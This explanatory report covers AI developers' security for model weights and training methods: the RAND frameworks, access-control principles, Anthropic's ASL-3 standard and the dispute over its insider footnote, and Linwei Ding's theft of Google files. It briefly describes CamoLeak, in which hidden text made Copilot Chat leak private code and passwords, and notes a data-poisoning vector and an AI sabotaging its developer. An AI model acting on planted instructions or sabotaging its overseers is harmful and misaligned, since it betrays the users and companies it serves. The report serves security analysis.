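# How well AI developers' security boundaries hold when staff, suppliers and information move between companies

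## What AI developers protect and how access is controlled

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the other companies that train the most capable AI models compete with one another, but they also hire from one another and buy training data and computing power from the same suppliers. They run models on machines that other companies own and let outside testers probe a model before its release. Each developer protects its most valuable assets with a security perimeter, meaning the technical, physical and contractual controls that limit who can reach them. The perimeter has to let some people through, because engineers need to read the code to improve a training method and testers need to use a model to test it. How much these people can take away with them depends on the asset.

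### The assets and how each can leave

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The research organisation RAND (2024) devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them for two reasons. The first is that weights concentrate the whole cost of training, and RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. The second is that weights are easier to guard than most other assets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network, works well against theft, and most employees who use a model never need to read the raw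 numbers. Even so, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to these insights, which are much harder to contain than weights. Its definition includes model architectures, training algorithms, ways of cleaning data, and techniques that make a finished model run faster or reason better. It also includes methods that developers apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This knowledge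 is held in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads, often in all four at once.

Some insights are large, such as a custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences, and these can be the most valuable. Experts told the researchers that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. According to the researchers' notes on how participants talked about insights, a person can convey one in a 30-minute call, and knowing what does not work is also valuable. If a departing employee remembers which experiments failed, a scan of files would not detect that knowledge.

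Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in their value to the receiver. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. An insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's lead in algorithms was equivalent to having roughly three times the computing power. A rival developer could use such a lead immediately, though many other thieves could do little with it.

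Training data is partly outside a developer's control, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The data they commission is more revealing. Developers pay outside workers to write sample answers and to grade or correct the model's answers, and they have to give these workers written instructions. The instructions indicate which weaknesses the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of an insight but include strategies for curating data, so by their definition a grading guide is closer to an insight than to a dataset.

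The last group is plans, including release dates, research priorities, chip orders and deals under negotiation. Like short insights, they leak in conversation, but many lose their value quickly. A secret release date has no value after the release, while a list of the research directions a competitor has chosen to fund stays valuable for longer.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability through the product itself, using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, using answers from a large "teacher" model to train a smaller and cheaper "student". To copy a rival's model, a company opens accounts with the rival's service, sends a great many prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't need the rival's weights or secret code. RAND listed distillation in 2024 among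 the ways of stealing a model, separately from model extraction, in which an attacker uses the answers to work out the weights themselves. Researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary customer access. Passwords and permissions do little against distillation, since the imitator has access as a customer. A developer can watch for suspicious patterns of queries and limit how many answers one account can get, and RAND puts both measures at the third of its five levels of security.

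### The rules of access, and what they leave open

Most of the ideas developers use to control access are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles for designing secure systems that security engineers still cite. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. For example, an engineer working to make a model answer faster needs to run the model but not to open the code that cleans the training data. If someone hijacks that engineer's account, or the engineer turns against the company, the loss is limited to what the account could reach.

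Three more of the principles matter when companies share people and suppliers. Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys is sturdier than a lock with one. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access until someone grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The principle of least common mechanism is that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. A supplier that serves several competing developers is a common mechanism in this sense, although the principle was meant for computer programs.

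Least privilege limits what a person can reach. It does not settle where the information may go next, and that problem had occupied the designers of military systems before 1975. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, offered a mathematical model of security in a technical report for MITRE, an American research organisation. The background, according to the course notes in METU's *Data Protection and Security*, was the worry of the US Air Force about mainframe computers that many users shared. The model gives a level of confidentiality to every subject (a person or a program acting for one) and to every object (a file, for instance). If L(x) stands for the level of x, the two rules are:

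- **No read up.** A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No write down.** If a subject can read object a and write to object b at the same time, then L(b) ≥ L(a).

The first rule lets people read only the files they are cleared to see. The second is meant to stop a cleared user, or a malicious program running under that user's name, from copying the contents of a secret file into a public one. Bell and LaPadula added it after their first report, when they began to treat reading and writing as different kinds of access. The argument for the model's security is inductive. If the computer starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every permitted step from such a state leads to another that obeys them, then no sequence of permitted steps can break them. In practice somebody has to be able to declassify documents, so the model exempts "trusted subjects" from the second rule,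 but its mathematics provides no way to decide whom to trust.

Under role-based access control, people receive the permissions attached to their job, such as membership of the team that runs the main training, and lose them when they leave that role. A stricter version also checks the project, the location and the condition of the device before it opens a file. Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. This is a strong control for model weights because stealing them involves copying a very large file, which is a distinct action that a second person can refuse.

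None of these controls stops an authorised person from passing on what they are allowed to read. Bell and LaPadula's proof covers only subjects and objects inside the computer, not what people remember. Suppose a researcher with the right permissions reads a training recipe on Monday and describes it on Friday to a friend who works for a competitor. The system granted a legitimate read, and the "writing down" happened in a conversation that no software controls. Two-person approval makes no difference here, because the second person approved only the reading. Least privilege still helps by reducing how many people could have that conversation and how much each could say. Beyond that, the developer relies on confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and discovering the disclosure.

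AI coding assistants, which many developers' employees use, have also opened a gap inside the system. An assistant that can search a company's whole codebase has wider permissions than any one of its users, so it can answer an ordinary question with a passage from a file that the person asking has no right to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this leakage as a threat and point to CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in text that the assistant would read and make it reveal source code and passwords from private repositories. Under the 1975 rule, an assistant, like an employee, should have only the access that its task requires.

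### Who is trying to get in

How strict the controls have to be depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report ranks attackers by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 report uses the same scale. Each level's budget is an upper limit for a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
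| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

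The third row includes insiders, meaning employees or contractors with authorised access who could misuse it or leak information by accident. A disgruntled engineer lacks a criminal syndicate's ten hackers and million dollars, but already has access. RAND puts the two at the same level because stopping either takes about the same investment from the defender, although the necessary measures overlap only in part. A developer claiming protection at level 3 therefore has to take both sets of measures.

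Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the defences that should stop an attacker of the same number. A developer at SL2 may have excellent passwords, encryption and software updates, but its defences are not expected to withstand its own staff. RAND says this explicitly and calls insiders one of the biggest risks that remain at that level. The levels of attack are also cumulative, so an intelligence service in the fourth row can do everything in the rows above it and can also recruit an employee.

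### Levels of defence for weights

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It compiled 38 ways of getting at the weights, called attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, break-ins and a military takeover of the building. One category is supply-chain attacks, which go through a supplier or software component that the target trusts. RAND scored each vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A measure against a vector enters the benchmark at the lowest level where the vector's score exceeds 1. RAND made adjustments after several rounds of discussion with the experts.

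Each security level leaves fewer ways to reach the file that holds the model's weights. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. At SL3, few people have access, and they work through an interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. Sensitive actions need several approvals, and the developer runs an insider-threat programme to detect misuse. At SL4, the storage is isolated and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. All these measures rely on the weights being one large object kept in a few known places.

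### Levels of defence for insights

There is no such object for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report in July 2026, drawing on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten took part remotely. The researchers also held eight follow-up interviews and searched the literature. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and describe 38 of them as inherited from the earlier framework. The 2024 list also had 38 vectors, but the two sets don't match exactly. Distillation, for example, is named only in the 2024 list.

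The six new vectors are more telling than the total. One is a technical attack in which somebody poisons training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place where the attacker can collect them. The remaining five turn on what people know, say or display:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them;
- elicitation, a conversation that an intelligence officer or a competitor steers towards secrets while the other person thinks it is shop talk;
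- surveillance of a workplace from outside, through a window or with a long-range microphone;
- hidden cameras or microphones inside the building;
- shoulder surfing, which means reading somebody's screen in person.

An attacker could use any of these vectors to steal a paragraph of text, though not terabytes of weights. The experts rated several vectors, including the risk from former employees, as feasible even for an OC1 attacker, because they rely on the defender's human error and require little skill. On shoulder surfing, the report cites a 2016 study in which testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

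The researchers propose five insight security levels, in addition to the measures for weights. The first adds little to basic computer security practices. A developer may choose different levels for its two assets, for instance level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

At Level 2, managers should share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and the developer introduces role-based access and a structured exit process for departing staff. The developer promptly revokes a leaver's access, recovers laptops and storage devices, and reminds the person of the confidentiality agreement. It also asks the leaver to confirm that any company data in personal accounts has been returned or deleted. The developer largely has to take the leaver's word for this, because an employer cannot normally search a private account.

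Serious defence against insiders begins at Level 3. Compartmentalisation, which divides information so that no one person or system holds all of it, becomes formal. Each compartment has its own codeword, list of authorised people and confidentiality agreement. An insider-threat programme screens new hires, makes spot checks and runs software that learns each account's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as a burst of downloads from an unfamiliar repository. Level 3 also bans private devices and USB sticks from research work.

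At level 4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Each copy carries a hidden mark identifying its recipient, and the developer plants slightly false versions of a recipe (canary traps) so that a leaked version points to the leaker. Staff in powerful positions must take holidays and rotate their duties, because a stand-in may notice what the usual person has been hiding. They report personal relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit papers and blog posts for review. Guards may search bags at the exit.

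Level 5 restricts the most sensitive insights to staff who hold a government security clearance or have passed an equivalent check. Each works in only one compartment. Employees cannot work remotely, need approval to travel, and may have to live on or next to the site.

A worked example in the report follows one request under increasingly strict controls. At a fictional company, a researcher who selects training data wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. With no compartments, a colleague on the recipe team pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, a cleared colleague writes a summary that omits the recipe's techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring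 system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary is marked so that any leak could be traced to her. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and it is carried to her building on a storage device while two people watch.

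The researcher learns less at each step, and so would a spy who had taken over her account. But the members of the recipe team know the recipe at every level and could describe it to a new employer. Compartments can ensure that a departing employee knows only one recipe instead of five, but they cannot prevent the employee from sharing that one. The report relies on screening before employment, monitoring during it and legal reminders afterwards to address this risk.

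### The cost of secrecy, and how solid the ratings are

The experts wanted information kept in compartments, regarded insiders and human intelligence as primary risks, and largely agreed on what the two lowest security levels should contain. They split over measures that would slow research or sour the working atmosphere. The two sides did not generally dispute that strong security is needed or that it is expensive, but they disagreed about whether it is worth it for a particular company with particular secrets. Opinion on physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, split by profession. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted their value, while those with a background in intelligence mostly thought them essential.

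There are serious objections to the upper levels. Researchers often make progress by combining a finding about data with one about architecture, and strict compartments prevent this. A developer that adopts level 5 might protect its methods but fall behind because it develops too few new ones. Staff who dislike living next to the office can also move to a competitor, and each would then be a former employee with valuable knowledge. The argument for the restrictions is that one conversation can give away a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the decision to the developers. Their panel was not well placed to settle it anyway, because it gave little voice to the people who would have to work under the restrictions. The table of participants lists one person under AI research and one under AI safety, against eight under security engineering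 and security leadership.

Both reports rest on expert judgement, and neither measures how often break-ins occur. In the 2024 report, a feasibility score is the rough likelihood that one operation by an attacker of a given class would succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. Not every expert supplied a number, so RAND describes the published figures as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than as averages. Opinions diverged most on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Supply chains and human intelligence cover most of what can go wrong when developers share suppliers and staff. The experts largely agreed that the risk from insiders is significant.

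The scoring for the 2026 report was coarser. Participants answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible and whether a defence could mitigate it, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix deals with compartmentalisation, and no table of scores appears elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot see how many of the 20 participants considered a former employee dangerous. The levels are a sound guide to which defence addresses which threat, but they do not measure how much a developer would reduce its losses by moving from level 2 to level 3.

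### Five questions for every case

Asking the same questions about each actual incident can fill some of the gaps in the ratings. The first question is what crossed, or could have crossed, the security perimeter. News reports tend to refer to stolen "secrets" or "data", but these terms can cover model weights, a training recipe, a grading guide or a release date, which differ widely in value and in how well they can be protected.

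The second question is how the material left. The same document can leave on a USB stick, through a supplier's hacked server or in the memory of an employee who joins another company, and each route needs its own defence. The third question is therefore which control should have stopped the loss. Sometimes the control existed and failed, and sometimes the developer never had it. In other cases no known control would have worked, because the person was allowed to read the material.

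Copying information leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing. RAND observes that the most persistent intruders usually stay undetected for years, and a conversation between former colleagues may never come to light. The absence of reported leaks is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

The last question is whether there is evidence that the receiving company used the information. Use is harder to prove than possession because developers work on similar problems with similar tools, and a competitor that adopts a method soon after hiring someone who knew it may have found it independently. Strong evidence of copying would be a planted error that appears in the competitor's version, or a log that shows its staff opening the file. Without such evidence, a claim of use depends on timing and on how closely the two methods resemble each other.

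## Anthropic's security standard for model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a standard for protecting its model weights. The standard lists the attackers the company promises to stop and those it does not, so outsiders can compare both lists with the controls Anthropic describes.

The standard is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary policy that the company first issued in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard against misuse by the model's users and a security standard against theft. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 security when it could no longer rule out that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that it could do all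 the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but could not rule it out because the model did so much better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

### What Anthropic has to do under ASL-3

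ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It must identify who might steal the weights and how, adopt controls against those methods, plan audits, and document how models that run on a partner's machines meet the same criteria. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for this. When it activated ASL-3, the share was 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" jobs.

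An earlier version of the policy listed specific measures. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with outcomes to achieve, so that it could change its defences as threats changed. This is sensible engineering, but outsiders no longer have a list of measures to check.

According to the activation report, Anthropic considered six routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion (including coercion of staff), cloud systems, the expansion of limited permissions, and the final removal of the data. It added more than 100 controls. For example, company laptops run only approved programs, and changes to the code that guards the weights need a cryptographic signature and, in some cases, extra reviewers.

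### Two people for every request

Anthropic calls its form of multi-party authorisation "two-party control". An employee who needs access to the weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, which someone who has stolen only a password does not have.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request.
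4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

A criminal who takes over one engineer's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone. Because of the time limit, few permissions are open at any moment, so an unexpected one is easier to spot.

The weak point of two-person approval is the second person, because someone who approves many routine requests may stop reading the reasons, and two employees who conspire can approve each other's requests. One remedy is to reduce the number of requests. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

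### Slowing the way out

Anthropic keeps model weights in secure computing environments and uses egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave them. Because the weights are large, an attacker who has broken in and copies them at full speed causes a surge in outgoing traffic, which the security systems can detect and block. If the attacker copies slowly enough to stay under the limit, the theft takes longer, giving defenders more time to notice other signs of the intrusion, such as an odd login or an unfamiliar program. Egress limits can work even if most other defences have already failed.

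A transfer takes t = 8S / r seconds, where S is the size in bytes, r is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A 1-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 800 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and 800,000 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Smaller secrets take proportionally less time.

| What leaves | Assumed size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
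|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | about 13 minutes | about 9 days |
| The code of a training pipeline, 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 1.6 milliseconds | 1.6 seconds |
| A page of notes | 3 kilobytes | 2.4 microseconds | 2.4 milliseconds |

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because they can fit on a page of notes. To make a page of notes take a day to transfer, the company would have to limit the connection to about 0.3 bits a second, which is too slow for anyone to work.

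Even for weights, a nine-day transfer time helps only if somebody notices the theft before the transfer finishes. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would lose some quality but reduce the transfer to a little over two days. A thief can also avoid the network altogether by carrying the weights out of the building on a disk.

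In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems as "preliminary" and did not disclose the rate. It expected to reach limits "low enough that exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", which implies that it had not yet done so. It reported that setting limits had an immediate benefit because it forced staff to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also wrote that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

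Two-party control is also poorly suited to protecting insights. A team improving a training recipe has to read it every day, and if a colleague had to approve each reading, the approval would soon become a formality.

Anthropic's October 2024 plans included clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, which were to cover "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that engineers choose for a training run). They also included decoys, such as fake model weights, and sweeps of the offices with detection equipment. But the company called these plans non-binding, and success under the ASL-3 security standard depends only on keeping the weights safe. The activation report assigns other intellectual property to a "broader security approach" and sets no standard for it, so Anthropic could lose its best training recipe to a competitor and still comply with ASL-3.

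### Which attackers count

Anthropic promises to protect its model weights against politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The promise also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can exploit flaws nobody else knows of.

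The justification is that a model at this level would add little to the harm such attackers can already do. Anthropic left defence against states to ASL-4, which it had not yet specified in detail.

A footnote qualifies the promise about employees, and Anthropic rewrote it on 14 May 2025, eight days before activation. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 31 March, the company would "mitigate most insider risk" and left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" and put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The footnote defines both kinds of insider:

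- A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights".
- A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

"Sophisticated" in this footnote describes a person's access, not their skill. It covers even a junior engineer who may request an hour's access to the weights, but not a prodigiously skilled hacker in the accounts department. So although two-party control applies to employees who request access to the weights, Anthropic does not promise that this control will stop them. ASL-3 is weaker here than RAND's third level, which makes no exception for the staff who work closest to the weights.

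### The dispute over the change

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its updates page and explained its reasons in the policy's changelog. On weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing prompts that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights hardly changed the risk. For models that can do research, it was concerned about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

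The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed the day after activation, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He argued that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the new definition covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who handles the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also doubted that a company not protected against its own engineers could be well protected against organised crime, because criminals commonly hack an employee and use that person's access.

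Read literally, Anthropic's promise covers the hacked account, since criminal groups remain in scope. But the defences against insiders and hackers overlap, so a company that cannot stop an engineer from copying the weights will find it hard to stop somebody who controls that engineer's laptop.

Greenblatt thought the lower standard was defensible for the weapons threshold. He objected to it more strongly for models that automate research, because a less careful developer could steal one and use it to speed up its own work. ASL-3 also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, not just the first model that needed it.

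Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic's defences had met the new wording but not the old, in which case the company might briefly have breached its own policy. He conceded that innocent explanations were possible, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The dates are consistent with his suspicion but do not prove it, because Anthropic has not said which controls were working on 13 May. He also considered other developers' security commitments worse.

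Anthropic did answer a similar complaint that month, about its promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the only one of these that is not part of Anthropic.

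The new definition was unclear even to people who worked with it. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka asked in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* whether it covered staff at the cloud companies that run Claude. If it did not, he argued, the standard required protection against those companies' espionage teams, and Anthropic was probably in breach. He had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean 50 to 100 people and estimated that the broader reading included 2,000 to 3,000.

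Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company also applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, considered Habryka's scenario out of scope. He did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber those who fell under the definition.

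Karnofsky had understood the term to mean people authorised to access the weights, whereas the footnote refers to the systems that process them. He was "not sure (even after asking around)" why Anthropic had worded it that way. This admission is more damaging than anything in the argument about dates, because the value of the promise depends on how many people it leaves out, and a representative defending it could not explain why Anthropic defined that group as it did. Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

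### The rewrite of February 2026

The next version, 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole policy. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic explained why it rewrote the policy and said the old version had pushed it to build stronger safeguards. The company had also hoped that, as models became more capable, it could work with governments on protections that a single company can hardly achieve alone. It concluded that some parts of this plan had worked and others had not.

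Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that it met the required standard, it had to restrict the release of the model and the training of stronger ones. If interim measures also failed, it had to delete the weights. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw almost nothing left to bind the company's release decisions. Security goals are now in the roadmap, along with goals for alignment, safeguards and policy, and he asked why they were not in the policy itself. In his reading, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each release and also decides what counts as one.

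Anthropic has changed the roadmap once, in April 2026, when it reported that it had launched a set of planned "moonshot" research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. Version 3.1 of the policy, issued the same day, made it clearer that the company may pause development even where the policy does not require it. The published summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3, the last from May 2026, do not mention insiders, so they don't show whether Karnofsky got his clarification.

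### Who has checked

Anthropic holds four certifications that required external audits: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These cover information security and AI management in general, and many kinds of company hold them. None of them tests whether a criminal group could steal model weights. Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements. The activation report does not name these auditors or reproduce their findings, but it lists "resolving and reducing" exceptions and bypasses to the company's controls among the remaining tasks, so some existed when ASL-3 came into force.

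Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to plan audits, including independent tests by expert attackers, but did not have to complete one before activating the standard. Its chief executive and the designated officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the Trust. Anthropic also committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Such a review could be more searching, but a Risk Report covers the risks of all deployed models, and reviewing it does not test the security of a particular building or network.

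The public has only Anthropic's word on several points, including the speed of the egress limit, the number of people who can request access to the weights, the number of exceptions, and whether anyone has tried to steal the weights. Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew the egress limit could copy the weights at a rate just below it, but it's harder to see how a rough count of the people with access would help an attacker.

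### Other developers and the law

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale directly. They recommend defences in line with level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so on weapons Google's recommendation is no stricter about insiders than Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses its own capability grades, and for models with "High" capability it calls for measures including least privilege, several layers of defence and regular independent audits. Both frameworks are also commitments that the companies set for themselves.

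The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers a way to show they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, and must include insiders. The code also asks for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. A signatory can screen these people without claiming that it could stop them, and Anthropic's own promise excludes much the same group, which it calls sophisticated insiders.

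California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". This clause does not cover training methods, and the law sets no minimum level of protection. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

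## Insiders at Google and OpenAI

A developer's employees work inside its security perimeter, and federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged two engineers with abusing that position. Linwei Ding copied files his job at Google allowed him to read, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked at OpenAI, allegedly recorded meetings he had no right to attend. He has pleaded not guilty.

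### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to a March 2024 press release from the US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they support. His employment agreement, cited in the department's original indictment, barred him from keeping confidential documents or copies of them.

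The documents he took described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. A company with these documents would still have to train a model, but it would know how Google builds the supercomputers used for training.

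Google used data loss prevention software, which scans for confidential files leaving the network. Ding got past it by copying text from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. The software presumably missed the PDFs because they no longer resembled the source files.

An egress limit would not have stopped him either. Even if his PDFs were a hundred times as large as plain text, 2,000 pages would take only about eight minutes to send over a 10-megabit connection.

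The reported size of the theft grew as the case went on, partly because prosecutors switched from counting files to counting pages. The original indictment cited more than 500 files. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a superseding indictment that raised the number to more than 1,000. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gave the figure as more than 2,000 pages. Spread evenly over the period in the original indictment, 1,000 files is about three a day, a rate that a system looking for sudden bursts of copying could easily miss.

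Press accounts also differ on when Ding copied the files, because they tend to merge three events. The first is a long series of uploads, which ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 according to the original indictment but ended in April 2023 according to the trial evidence and the judge's later ruling. Both end dates can be right, since the indictment covered every confidential file and the jury considered only the documents charged as trade secrets. The second is a further upload in early December 2023. The third came later that month, when Ding downloaded the trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer.

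### Two Chinese companies and a borrowed badge

On about 13 June 2022, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, sent Ding emails about becoming its chief technology officer. By the dates in the indictment, this was about three weeks after Ding's first upload, not several months as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. Investors heard that he owned 20 percent of the company.

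By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build a platform for training large models. He told Google about neither company. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm with a training camp for start-ups. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

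According to the original indictment, Google missed Ding's earlier uploads but noticed when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Six days later he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public Google material in his possession, but did not mention the hundreds of files in his first account. He resigned on 26 December.

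Three days later, Google learned of the Beijing presentation. It suspended Ding's access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also discovered that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in December, so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

Google took more than 18 months from the first upload to question Ding, and about 19 months to find the main theft. It ended its first inquiry after Ding's assurance, although a search of its own logs on 8 December would have exposed him. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the files less than two weeks before he resigned, so after he had signed the statement about deleting everything. RAND's second level of protection for insights includes much the same declaration from departing staff.

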